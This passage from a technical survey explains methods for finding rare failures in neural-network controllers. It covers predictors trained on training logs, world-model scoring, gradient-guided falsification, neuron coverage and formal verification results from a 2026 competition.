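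Each training example consists of a scenario $x$, a description $\theta$ of the version of the controller that ran it, and the outcome. The description gives the stage of training and, for the humanoid, how much random noise the training program added to the controller's actions to make it explore. The researchers left out the beginning of training, when the controller failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 driving runs and the last 200,000 humanoid runs.

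For each test of the finished controller, the search program draws a new random batch of scenarios and runs the one that the predictor rates as riskiest. Each batch held 1,000 race tracks for the driving controller and 10,000 starting poses for the humanoid.

Uesato and colleagues explain why this can work with a simplified case. Suppose the true failure probability is a product,

$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

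where $g$ measures how hard the scenario is and $h$ how weak the controller is. If an early version of the humanoid falls once in 110 runs, it produces 100 falls in 11,000 runs, a thousandth of what the finished version needs. That may be enough to learn $g$. The predictor will still have a poor estimate of $h$ for the finished version, but this does no harm, because $h$ multiplies every scenario's risk by the same number. A pose with $g = 0.8$ ranks above one with $g = 0.2$ whether $h$ is 1 or 0.00001.

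Real controllers do not follow this formula exactly, because some scenarios become easy early in training while others stay hard until the end. A network can learn these differences if the log contains enough failures from later versions of the controller, but those versions fail least often.

### What the predictor saved

Uesato and colleagues tested five controllers for each task. The table gives the median results.

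| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to first failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in runs | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Time to first failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to first failure, with predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Reduction in time, including training | 27-fold | 61-fold |

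Choosing the tests takes time, as does training the predictor. A random humanoid test took about 2.5 seconds and a guided one about 11, because the program first had to rate 10,000 poses. Those extra seconds would hardly matter with a simulator that needs half a minute per run.

The researchers set the batch sizes without tuning them. When they later tried batches a tenth of the original size, the median number of runs rose to 23 for driving and 173 for the humanoid. Batches ten times larger than the original, which rely more on the predictor, lowered it to 3 and 11.

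The predictor also reduced the number of runs needed to estimate how often a controller fails. The program used importance sampling, accepting each random scenario with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95 percent confidence, it needed 750 runs for driving, while random sampling needed 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs, while random sampling needed 510,000. The true rates came from millions of random runs, so this result also suggests that the predictor did not overlook most of the failures. But an estimate within a factor of three could still miss up to two thirds of the failure probability.

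Saved versions also give testers a choice of controller, which is useful because the last version is not always the safest. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid controller from different points in training and found that reliability rose and fell. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The predictor, which had been trained on data from the weaker versions, helped select a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

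### Replaying recorded failures

A tester can use the log without training anything by running the finished controller on every scenario that an earlier version failed. Uesato and colleagues call this prioritized replay, because it starts with the most recent failures. For the humanoid, it starts with the failures that happened with the least noise in the controller's actions, since noise could have caused the others.

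Replay needed a median of 10,000 runs to find a humanoid failure, about one-eleventh as many as random testing but about 300 times as many as the predictor. One controller no longer failed in any of its recorded failure cases, and for that one, replay followed by random testing took 220,000 runs. Replay also failed on the driving task, because the developers had trained those controllers on harder tracks than the ones used for testing. Fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that could come up in a test, and the finished controllers passed on all of those tracks.

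Replay does very well on other tasks. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) replayed recorded failures on a car-parking controller and found 31 failures, while the two best versions of their own search tool found 13 and 27. However, replay can only find scenarios already in the log, which a developer may have reviewed before.

### Searching for the highest predicted risk

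Biagiola and Tonella's tool, INDAGO, also trains a predictor on the log, but it finds risky scenarios by changing a scenario step by step to raise the predicted risk, rather than by drawing random batches. At each step, it computes which of the scenario's numbers most affects the prediction and changes that number in the direction that raises the risk. This requires only the predictor's gradient, so a tester needs the training log but not the controller's weights. The search can start from random scenarios or recorded failures, and it can either change a single scenario repeatedly (hill climbing) or combine parts of several (a genetic algorithm).

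The INDAGO experiments covered parking, a walking humanoid and a simulated car that drives from camera images. The table shows the average number of failures in 100 tests. In the second row, the program picks the riskiest scenario from a large random batch, as Uesato and colleagues did.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Riskiest of a random batch | 13 | 1 | 5 |
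| INDAGO, hill climbing from recorded failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm from recorded failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The genetic algorithm found the most failures, but on the driving task they were mostly of one kind. Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing because the failures it found were more varied. They also resumed training on the failing scenarios and found that the controllers could learn to pass them, so the failures were avoidable.

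These gains are far smaller than 3,100-fold. One reason is that the controllers failed about once in 100 random tests, so no method could find a first failure more than about 100 times faster than random testing. The predictors also had much less training data. The humanoid log covered fewer than 7,000 runs, compared with the 200,000 that Uesato and colleagues used, and picking the riskiest scenario from a random batch did no better than random testing on the humanoid. On held-out parts of the log, only about a quarter of the scenarios flagged by the parking and driving predictors had failed, and the predictors missed more than 80 percent of the failures. A weak predictor can still be useful if the scenarios it flags fail much more often than random ones.

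INDAGO-Nexus, which Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) introduced in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, looks for scenarios that are far from those already selected as well as high in predicted risk. Among the candidates that do well on both, it picks the one with the best balance. Bartlett and colleagues ran 50 searches with each tool and grouped the failures by the path the car took or by how the humanoid fell. INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 7 kinds of parking failure, compared with 5 for INDAGO, and 5.5 kinds of driving failure, compared with 3. Both found one kind of humanoid failure. On parking, the extra variety came with fewer failures in total, 10 compared with INDAGO's 14.5.

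Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus found its first failure 18 to 67 percent sooner than INDAGO. This difference may mostly reflect the two methods' stopping rules, and it probably has little to do with diversity. INDAGO keeps improving each scenario until a fixed time limit, while INDAGO-Nexus stops when its candidates no longer improve. INDAGO's time to the first parking failure was almost constant, with a median of 150.5 and an interquartile range of only 0.03. The times would have varied much more if they had depended on luck.

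### Imagining the whole run

Unlike these predictors, Xu and colleagues' DreamTest uses the step-by-step observations, actions and rewards in the log. It trains a world model on them, which is a network that predicts what happens next in a run. Given a new scenario, the model predicts the controller's first action and the situation that follows, then the next action, and so on to the end of the run. This requires neither the simulator nor the controller.

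At every imagined step $t$, the model outputs two probabilities: $\hat d_t$, that the run ends at this step if it has lasted this long, and $\hat y_t$, that a run ending here is a failure. The score of an imagined run is

$$s = \sum_t w_t\,\hat y_t, \qquad w_t = \hat d_t\prod_{j<t}(1-\hat d_j),$$

where $w_t$ is the overall probability that the run ends at step $t$. Here is an example with three steps.

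| Step | Chance of ending here, if the run lasts this long | Overall chance of ending here | Predicted chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.3 |

The score is $0.10\times0.2 + 0.45\times0.8 + 0.45\times0.3 \approx 0.52$. DreamTest imagines several runs of each scenario and averages their scores.

The weights are needed because the model learns to recognise failure only from the last step of each recorded run. Its failure estimate for a step in the middle of a manoeuvre means little unless the run could plausibly end there. When Xu and colleagues instead scored each run by its highest failure estimate, the ranking of parking scenarios became little better than random.

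They measured each predictor by the area under its precision-recall curve. The area is 1 if every failing scenario ranks above every passing one, and about equal to the share of failing scenarios if the ranking is random. They then let each predictor choose 50 tests and counted the failures not already in the log. The driving task that INDAGO used runs in the DonkeyCar simulator.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
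|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking quality, random order | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.128 |
| Ranking quality, best other predictor | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| Ranking quality, DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| New failures in 50 tests, best other predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| New failures in 50 tests, DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gain in new failures | 29 percent | 22 percent | 79 percent |

Both humanoid gains could be due to chance. The counts of new failures also use each predictor's best result from up to three search algorithms, and a tester wouldn't know in advance which algorithm to use. Hill climbing was best for DreamTest on parking, while ranking 3,000 random tracks and running the top 50 worked better on DonkeyCar. With the genetic algorithm, DreamTest found fewer parking failures than INDAGO's type of predictor, 10.1 against 11.2.

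To find out what the imagined runs contribute, Xu and colleagues used the same trained world model to score each scenario without them. Ranking quality on the recorded outcomes fell from 0.393 to 0.177 on DonkeyCar and from 0.156 to 0.121 on parking. It barely changed on the humanoid, where the scenario is the robot's starting posture and speed. These may largely determine whether the robot stays upright, whereas a car's outcome depends on how it responds to a series of bends.

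The imagined runs only roughly match the real ones. After 30 steps on DonkeyCar, the average error was 0.55 on a standardised scale, only slightly below the 0.60 from always predicting the average recorded run. But for the search, ranking scenarios correctly matters more than predicting runs accurately, and the simulator checks every test the search selects.

The failures DreamTest found were also more varied in most comparisons. Xu and colleagues grouped the failing runs by behaviour and varied the number of clusters from 2 to 40, to avoid choosing a number that favoured their tool. When the program ranked random scenarios, DreamTest covered the most clusters on parking and the humanoid for almost every number of clusters. On DonkeyCar, several other predictors covered more when there were only a few broad clusters, but DreamTest covered the most when the runs were divided more finely.

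All this takes more preparation. Training one world model takes about 20 minutes for parking or the humanoid and an hour for DonkeyCar, and the best results used ten models. On parking, where about 1 in 70 random scenarios fails, random testing would find a first failure long before ten models had finished training. The models are worth training when the tester wants many failures or the simulator is slow. Finding 14.5 parking failures at random would take about 1,000 runs, or more than eight hours at thirty seconds each.

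### Stale labels

The finished controller may pass a scenario that an early version failed, so the logged outcome can be out of date. Xu and colleagues checked this by running the finished controllers on thousands of logged scenarios. Of 4,547 parking scenarios, 71 that were logged as failures now passed, and 20 that were logged as passes now failed.

Only 71 outcomes changed, or 2 percent, but these were most of the failures in the log because failures are so rare. The percentages in this table follow from the failure rates that Xu and colleagues report.

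| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios run again | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Recorded failures that now passed | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Share of all recorded failures | about 60 percent | about 59 percent | about 38 percent |
| Recorded passes that now failed | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Share of all current failures | about 30 percent | about 57 percent | about 44 percent |

Some of these changes are due to chance, because the humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators don't repeat runs exactly and Xu and colleagues ran each scenario only once. On the humanoid, the changes in the two directions nearly cancel out, as they would if many of these scenarios failed on some runs and passed on others.

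Stale labels can mislead the tester both when the predictor learns from them and when the tester uses them to evaluate the predictor. On parking, DreamTest's ranking quality was 111 percent higher than that of the best other predictor when measured against the recorded outcomes, but 97 percent higher when measured against the new outcomes. On DonkeyCar, the lead shrank from 49 to 39 percent.

A tester could update part of the log by rerunning the roughly 118 recorded failures among the parking scenarios, which would take about an hour at thirty seconds a run. Rerunning all 4,547 scenarios would take 38 hours, but rerunning only the failures would miss any scenarios that used to pass and now fail.

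### Searches that find what they started from

INDAGO and INDAGO-Nexus start their searches from recorded failures, so they can easily return the same failures. On DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm guided by DreamTest found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the log and the other 3.8 fell into about one behavioural cluster. When DreamTest ranked new random tracks instead, it found 12.2 new failures in about five clusters. Xu and colleagues suggest that the more accurate predictor made the problem worse because it kept the search close to a road it correctly rated as dangerous, while less accurate predictors let the search move away and find new failures.

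The earlier results may contain many such copies. INDAGO's genetic algorithm found 42 driving failures when it started from recorded failures and 5 when it started from random tracks. The difference could come from better starting points or from counting repeated failures, and we can't tell which from the totals alone.

Xu and colleagues treat a failure as new if its scenario differs from every recorded failure in at least one number after rounding to four decimal places. This excludes exact copies, but a recorded parking failure would count as new if the starting heading of the car under test changed by a thousandth of a circle. Their clusters of behaviour better indicate whether a search has found a different problem.

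### When the finished controller fails in new ways

The approach described so far assumes that the finished controller fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures. Uesato and colleagues state this assumption and accept that the approach is insufficient if the failures are completely different. A hypothetical case shows how badly it can fail then.

Suppose two kinds of scenario, A and B, each make up 1 percent of all scenarios. Earlier versions failed often in A and occasionally in B, so the predictor rates A as the most dangerous, then B, then everything else. Later training fixed all the failures in A, but the finished controller still fails in B once in 100 runs, so random testing needs 10,000 tests on average to find a failure. The guided search reaches B only when its batch contains no scenario from A.

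| Batch size | Expected tests to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 (random testing) | 10,000 |
| 10 | about 1,150 |
| 100 | about 430 |
| 1,000 | about 2.3 million |

With batches of 100, the out-of-date predictor still saves many tests. With batches of 1,000, nearly every batch contains a scenario from A, and the search spends almost all its tests on a problem that no longer exists. Running random tests alongside the guided ones reduces this waste. The tester can also add each passed test to the predictor's training data, so that it gradually learns to classify A as safe.

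Biagiola and Tonella tested a milder version of this problem. They trained new controllers on easier scenarios, for example without parked cars, so that the finished controllers could handle most of their recorded failures. Replay then found 1 failure on parking, 1 on the humanoid and 2 on driving. INDAGO, starting from random scenarios, found 3 on each. When it learned from near-failures as well as failures, it found 3 on parking, 12 on the humanoid and 10 on driving. Biagiola and Tonella measured how close a run came to failing by the time taken to park, how near the humanoid's torso came to the height that counts as a fall, and how far the car strayed from the middle of the road.

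The log was therefore still useful after the controllers had stopped failing in most of the ways it recorded, but only with a guiding score written by someone who knew the task well enough. The experiment doesn't cover a controller with an entirely new weakness, because the near-failures it used also came from the controller's own training.

Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest and other predictors on five sets of scenarios outside the range of the log. DreamTest ranked the scenarios better on average in all five sets, with the largest lead, 145 percent, for cars that started from positions beyond the recorded ones. It did poorly when the car had to park in a slot that never appeared in its training data. Its ranking quality there was 0.067, and its lead over the best alternative could be due to chance.

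### An independent check on a braking controller

Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tried Uesato and colleagues' predictor on a simulated car that must brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. They found that the predictor's performance varied widely with the training process. Since controllers don't improve steadily during training, an earlier version's failures may reveal little about the finished one. Their attempts to make training smoother had little effect on the predictor.

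Their alternative fits a Gaussian mixture, the type of model MDPFuzz uses, to the recorded failures and draws new scenarios from it. Engineers can add failures from other sources, such as accident data or their own judgement, and the program can refit the mixture after each new failure. The experiments did not use outside data. The table gives the average number of runs per failure over 100 failures.

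| Search | Same grip everywhere | A patch of road with different grip |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10,738 | 22,252 |
| Predictor | 6 | 36 |
| Gaussian mixture | 3,991 | 4 |
| Both in turn | 3 | 5 |

The mixture did badly on the simpler road, probably because the recorded failures there were far from the finished controller's failures. Alternating the two methods protected the search from the weakness of either one. Part of the improvement came from refitting the mixture whenever the predictor found a failure, so the search no longer relied on the training log alone.

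A tester may not have needed a log for the simpler task. Only the car's starting speed varied, following a normal distribution with a mean of 38 miles per hour and a standard deviation of 11. If the car crashes only at the highest speeds, a failure rate of 1 in 10,738 corresponds to speeds above about 79 miles per hour. A tester who guessed that fast starts are the hardest would have found a failure almost at once. The tester would then have to check that the crash was avoidable, because stopping from that speed within 100 metres requires braking at more than 6 metres per second squared, which is near the limit for many cars and impossible on a slippery road.

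### Logs from another training run

In all these experiments, the log came from the same training run as the controller. An outside tester is more likely to have a log from an older product or from a controller they trained themselves on the same task. The results above don't show how well a predictor transfers in that case.

Lin and colleagues distinguish block-shaped failures from isolated ones. A predictor trained on another controller's log might find the block-shaped failures, which depend mostly on the task, and miss the isolated ones.

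DreamTest would have a further problem with another controller's log, because its world model also learns to imitate the controller that produced the log. It would simulate the right environment but the wrong controller's behavior. Xu and colleagues suggest replacing the imitation with the real controller in future work. A tester who can feed observations to a sealed product could do this too, and would then need the other controller's log only to model the environment. The simulated observations would have to be accurate enough for the real controller to respond normally.

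A short trial can show whether a borrowed predictor works. If 1 in 70 parking scenarios fails, 50 random tests have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing 5 or more failures, so 5 failures among the predictor's first 50 choices would be strong evidence that it works. A trial without failures is harder to interpret when the controller is very reliable. Even the humanoid predictor, trained on the right log and needing 33 runs per failure, would find no failures in 50 tests about 21 percent of the time.

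## Looking inside the controller: gradients, internal signals and proofs

A tester who has the controller's weights can calculate how a small change to a scenario would affect every later decision. They can also record what the network computes during a run, or try to prove that no failure exists.

### Following a gradient through a run

Suppose a pole leans 2 degrees to the right and a run lasts two steps. The controller overreacts, and at each step moves the pole back by 1.5 times its lean. The tester can then add a push that shifts the pole by up to 2 degrees either way. If $x_t$ is the lean and $w_t$ the push, with positive values to the right, then

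$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 1.5\,x_t + w_t = -0.5\,x_t + w_t.$$

The run fails if the pole ends up leaning more than 2.5 degrees to the right. Without any pushes, the lean goes from 2 to −1 to 0.5 degrees, so the run passes with a margin of 2 degrees.

To reduce this margin, the search works backwards from the end of the run. The second push adds directly to the final lean, so each extra degree lowers the margin by 1. The first push adds to the lean after one step, but the controller overreacts to that lean, so each extra degree lowers the final lean by 0.5 and raises the margin by 0.5. The search should therefore push left first and then right. If it changes each push by twice its effect on the final lean, the pushes become −1 and 2, the lean goes from 2 to −2 to 3 degrees, and the run fails.

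A tester who could differentiate the environment but not the controller would choose the wrong first push, because the calculation would treat two pushes to the right as adding up. When the controller reacts, two pushes of 2 degrees to the right leave the pole leaning only 1.5 degrees, and the run passes.

The tester could also find the right direction without the weights by slightly changing one push at a time, running the scenario again and comparing the results. This takes one extra run per push, so two here but 500 for a cart-pole run with a push at every step. The backward calculation gives the effect of every push at once, usually with about as much computation as a few runs.

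A real network's reaction varies from state to state, so the gradient is accurate only for small changes. The search therefore takes a small step, runs the new scenario and calculates the gradient again.

### Where gradients mislead

The calculation needs derivatives of both the controller and the environment, but many simulators don't provide the environment's derivatives. The tester can then linearize the environment, replacing it at each moment with a straight-line approximation, or train a differentiable surrogate on recorded runs, as FalConN does for the floating magnet.

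Even exact derivatives can be useless if the environment changes abruptly. If a walking robot's foot clears a stump by 2 centimetres, lowering the foot by 1 centimetre makes no difference to the run, but lowering it by 3 makes the robot trip. The gradient at the original height does not reflect this. The cart-pole controller has a similar problem because it can only push left or right. A tiny change in the pole's lean usually doesn't change its choice, so a gradient through the run misses the point at which the choice flips. The values the network assigns to the two pushes change smoothly, but following their gradients leads to a different decision, which may not cause a failure.

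Long runs cause another problem because the search multiplies the effects of all the steps. A small disturbance that grows by 5 percent at every step is about 40 billion times as large after 500 steps, and the gradient is then accurate only for changes too small to matter. If the disturbance shrinks by 5 percent at every step, the gradient with respect to the first push is practically zero.

### The steam condenser experiment

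In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) combined a gradient search with random search. They tested it on a simulated steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, whose output also depends on earlier inputs. The search could vary the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01 over 35 seconds, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds.

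After each run, their program finds the time $t_*$ at which the run came closest to violating the requirement, and the nearest point $r_*$ where a violation begins. It then works backwards from $t_*$:

$$\lambda(t_*) = x(t_*) - r_*, \qquad \dot\lambda = -A(t)^{\top}\lambda, \qquad \delta w(t) = -B(t)^{\top}\lambda(t).$$

Here $x$ is the state of the whole system, including the network's memory. The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how small changes in the state and in the steam flow affect the system's motion. The vector $\lambda$ measures how much each part of the state matters at each moment, and $\delta w$ is the resulting change to the steam flow. This is the same calculation as in the pole example, but in continuous time.

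Yaghoubi and Fainekos call the method gray-box because it needs only the matrices $A$ and $B$, not the system's equations or the network's architecture. Simulink can calculate both matrices by going through a model block by block. The tester doesn't have to handle the weights but does need a model that contains them, which a vendor may refuse to share. Simulink can also estimate the matrices by perturbing the model, which would make the method usable on a black box, though slower and less accurate.

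They compared four searches, running each 50 times with a 60-second limit. Simulated annealing is a random search that usually keeps changes that lower the score but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The combined searches switched to the gradient after 50 random tests in a row, or 30 with annealing, failed to lower the robustness.

| | Random | Annealing | Random with gradient | Annealing with gradient |
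|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that found a failure | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Average number of runs | 600 | 600 | 87 | 62 |
| Average time | over 60 seconds | over 60 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13.1 seconds |
| Average lowest robustness | 0.0843 | 0.0503 | −0.0018 | −0.0016 |

The random searches made about 30,000 runs in total without a failure, so by the $3/n$ rule the failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. Random testing would then need at least 10,000 runs on average, more than 110 times the 87 runs needed by random search with the gradient. A random run took about 0.1 seconds. If 50 of the 87 runs were random, the other 37, which were guided, took about 0.3 seconds each, a small increase compared with the reduction in the number of runs.

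Gradient-based search alone did not find these failures. Starting from three constant steam flows, it lowered the robustness from around 0.2 to about 0.0003 but never below zero. One likely reason is that the search moves toward the nearest point where a violation begins, and $\lambda$ shrinks as the run approaches that point. Random search provides other starting points, from which a step may cross the boundary.

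The failures were also very slight, with an average violation of less than 0.002 in a pressure band 0.5 wide, so a small error in the simulation could turn some of them into passes. On a second system, with a five-layer network as controller, the gradient alone found a violation of $7.7\times10^{-7}$, which is even more doubtful.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the value of the gradient, either, because the gradient search can change the steam flow at every moment, and Yaghoubi and Fainekos don't report how finely the random searches could vary it. Domain knowledge can also work well on this kind of system without gradients. In the HECATE experiment, a search around engineers' tests found a failure of a steam condenser with a neural controller every time. The two experiments may have used different requirements and inputs, so their numbers of runs are not comparable.

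### Neuron coverage

A search can use signals from inside the network instead of a gradient. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) argues for such methods because four existing failure searches, none designed for neural networks, found no failures in several systems with neural controllers. However, some of those systems may have had no failures to find. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes a few early methods that guide the search with intermediate information from the controller.

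Many internal searches use neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test has activated. For a set of tests $T$, a set of neurons $N$ and an activation threshold $t$, it is

$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{\left|\{n \in N : f(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}\right|}{|N|},$$

where $f(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers check that their tests have run every line of a program. That check is of little use for a neural network because almost any input runs all of its code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a better measure of how thorough a set of tests is. On three networks that recognise handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images activated between 57.7 and 83.6 percent of the neurons.

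A controller's neuron coverage can reach its maximum before the search has found a failure. A single cart-pole run contains up to 500 decisions, and a few passing runs may activate every neuron that can be activated. Further tests would then not increase coverage, even if no test had started near a failure.

A finer measure divides each neuron's usual range of outputs into $k$ sections and counts the sections the tests reach. A network with 300 neurons and 1,000 sections per neuron has 300,000 sections, and one decision reaches at most 300. This measure can keep rising much longer, but many of the differences it counts may have no effect on the controller's actions.

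FalsifAI also looks at neuron activity over time, for instance by checking whether a neuron stays active for several steps. It favours inputs that produce new patterns, then tries to lower the robustness of the resulting runs. This suits controllers better than counting single activations, since a failure usually develops over many decisions. The method still assumes that unfamiliar network activity makes a failure more likely.

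The evidence for that assumption is weak. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a limited correlation between coverage and how well networks withstand altered inputs. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 studies and still list the relationship between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, argue that maximizing coverage treats activations that affect a decision the same as those that don't. The resulting test inputs can also become unrealistic.

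Most of this research concerns networks that classify single inputs. The link between coverage and failures is probably even weaker for controllers, because a new pattern of activity has to change a decision, and the changed decision has to cause a failure. Controllers often recover from bad decisions, as Pang and colleagues' steering experiment showed. Researchers could measure what coverage adds by running the same search with and without it, as Mazouni and Gotlieb did for MDPFuzz's density model.

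### Action values and sensitive inputs

STARLA groups states by the values that the network assigns to the possible actions. In cart-pole, for example, the network may assign 40 to a push to the left and 43 to a push to the right. If it assigns almost the same values in another state, STARLA can treat the two states as alike, even if the cart is in a different place. STARLA then describes each run by the groups of states it passed through and trains a predictor on runs labelled as passes or failures.

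With this, the tester gets a similarity measure without deciding how many degrees of lean equal a unit of distance. But the measure comes from the controller's own estimates, which may be wrong exactly where the controller fails. A controller that overrates a dangerous state will assign it values typical of a safe one, and STARLA may group the two together.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) introduced STARLA and calls it a "data-box" method. With the same number of runs, STARLA found significantly more failures than random testing on a cart-pole and a Mountain Car controller. Random testing is a weak baseline for judging the value of internal access, because STARLA also learns from labelled runs. A better comparison would give the same search a predictor trained only on the states, which an outside tester can often record.

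DRLFuzz uses gradients to change the starting state, which takes less compute than differentiating a whole run and doesn't require a differentiable simulator. But a gradient through the network alone covers only one decision at a time. In the pole example, it would show that more lean produces a stronger correction, but not that the correction leads to a failure one step later.

BayesWarp, a tool by Duan and colleagues, identifies the areas of each image that most affect the network's output and changes only those. It found more failures, and more varied ones, than other white-box tools with the same number of changes. The experiments used image classifiers, but the approach might also help with controllers that have large inputs. For the humanoid, a tester with access to the weights could perturb only the few numbers in the starting pose that affect the controller most.

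### Proving that no failure exists

A tester who has the weights can also prove statements about every input in a range. For example, a network might set the strength of a push based on the pole's lean $x$, which is between −1 and 1 degree. The network has two neurons, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, and adds their outputs. The tester wants to prove that the strength never exceeds 1.5.

Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so the two outputs sum to at most 2. That bound is too loose for a proof, but both neurons can't be active at once, so the tester splits the range of leans at zero. For leans to the right, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so the strength is at most 1. The same bound holds for leans to the left. These two cases cover every possible lean, which no number of test runs could do.

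Verification tools use the same method, called branch and bound, on much larger networks. They calculate bounds on each layer's output and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. In the worst case, every neuron doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have about $2\times10^{90}$ cases. Tools avoid nearly all of them by calculating tighter bounds that account for the relationships between neurons.

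Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how well current tools do this. The competition had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 tasks. In each task, a tool had a limited time to prove that a network meets a requirement or find an input that violates it. One benchmark uses 45 networks from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Some of this benchmark's 186 tasks originally took days, but three tools solved them all within the limit of 116 seconds per task, proving that the requirement was met in 139 and finding a violation in 47.

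The number of weights is a poor guide to what the tools can prove. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, completed all 18 proofs for an image classifier with 138 million weights, though some of those tasks allowed only one pixel to change. It solved only 38 of 60 tasks on much smaller image classifiers, where the organisers had deliberately included many tasks that were difficult to verify. The time a proof takes depends on the size of the network, but also on how many inputs the proof has to cover and how many neurons could be on for some of those inputs and off for others.

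Proofs can also be wrong because of errors in the tools. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, but only one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which its developers built with an AI coding tool over two months, came second in the competition and had no such answers. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

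Rounding creates a subtler problem. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 tasks, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 violations, so at least one task must have counted as both a proof and a violation. The rules allow this when a counterexample meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001. A tester who finds such a narrow violation in a controller should check it with more precise arithmetic before calling it a failure.

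### A black-box tool in the same competition

One entrant, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box. It first tries inputs spread evenly over the permitted range, then searches around those that produce the most extreme outputs. This relies on a guess that violations are most likely near those inputs. SobolBox entered 11 benchmarks, so it can be compared with tools that examine the network's internals.

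The table gives the number of violations that SobolBox, α,β-CROWN and n2v each found. To look for violations, n2v uses projected gradient descent, which follows the network's gradient and moves any value that leaves its permitted range back to the limit.

| Benchmark | Numbers in each input | α,β-CROWN | n2v | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
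| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Image generator | 5 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400 to 800 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Distorted digits | 792 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Indoor camera | 5,376 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Power grid | 22 to 402 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Encoded logic problems | 2 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Lattice networks | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total for these ten | | 165 | 146 | 152 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 662 | 644 | 203 |

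Across the first ten benchmarks, SobolBox found 92 percent as many violations as the winner and slightly more than n2v. On sentence classification, it found less than a third as many as either. A likely reason is the 20-second limit on each sentence task. On ACAS Xu tasks without a violation, SobolBox typically took about 66 seconds to finish its search. The number of inputs can't explain the drop, since SobolBox found every known violation on benchmarks with hundreds of inputs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that also uses projected gradient descent, found all 662 violations on sentence classification.

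Gradient searches did badly on the SoundnessBench benchmark, whose designers hid some violations where projected gradient descent is unlikely to find them. Across 60 tasks, SuperSimple found no violations, n2v found 14 and α,β-CROWN found 45. SobolBox was not entered in this benchmark. α,β-CROWN probably did best because it divides the inputs into cases and rules them out one by one, which doesn't depend on a gradient that leads to the violation.

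These results probably understate the value of gradients for testing a controller in a simulator. The competition limited time rather than the number of inputs, and a small network takes a tiny fraction of a second to evaluate, so a black-box tool can make up for the lack of a gradient by trying far more inputs. A tester whose simulator needs thirty seconds per run can't do this. The results therefore don't show how many simulator runs a gradient would save.

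When SobolBox finds no violation, it sometimes reports that the requirement holds, but its developers acknowledge that this is not a proof. On the image-generator benchmark, it missed two of the 12 known violations and received two penalties for incorrect results, probably because it reported those two requirements as met.

### From a network to a closed loop

Most of the competition's benchmarks concern a network on its own. The ACAS Xu requirements specify which advice the network should give in certain situations, but they don't require that the aircraft stay apart once the pilots follow it. A violation may therefore do no harm in flight, and a network that meets all ten requirements could still let two aircraft collide.

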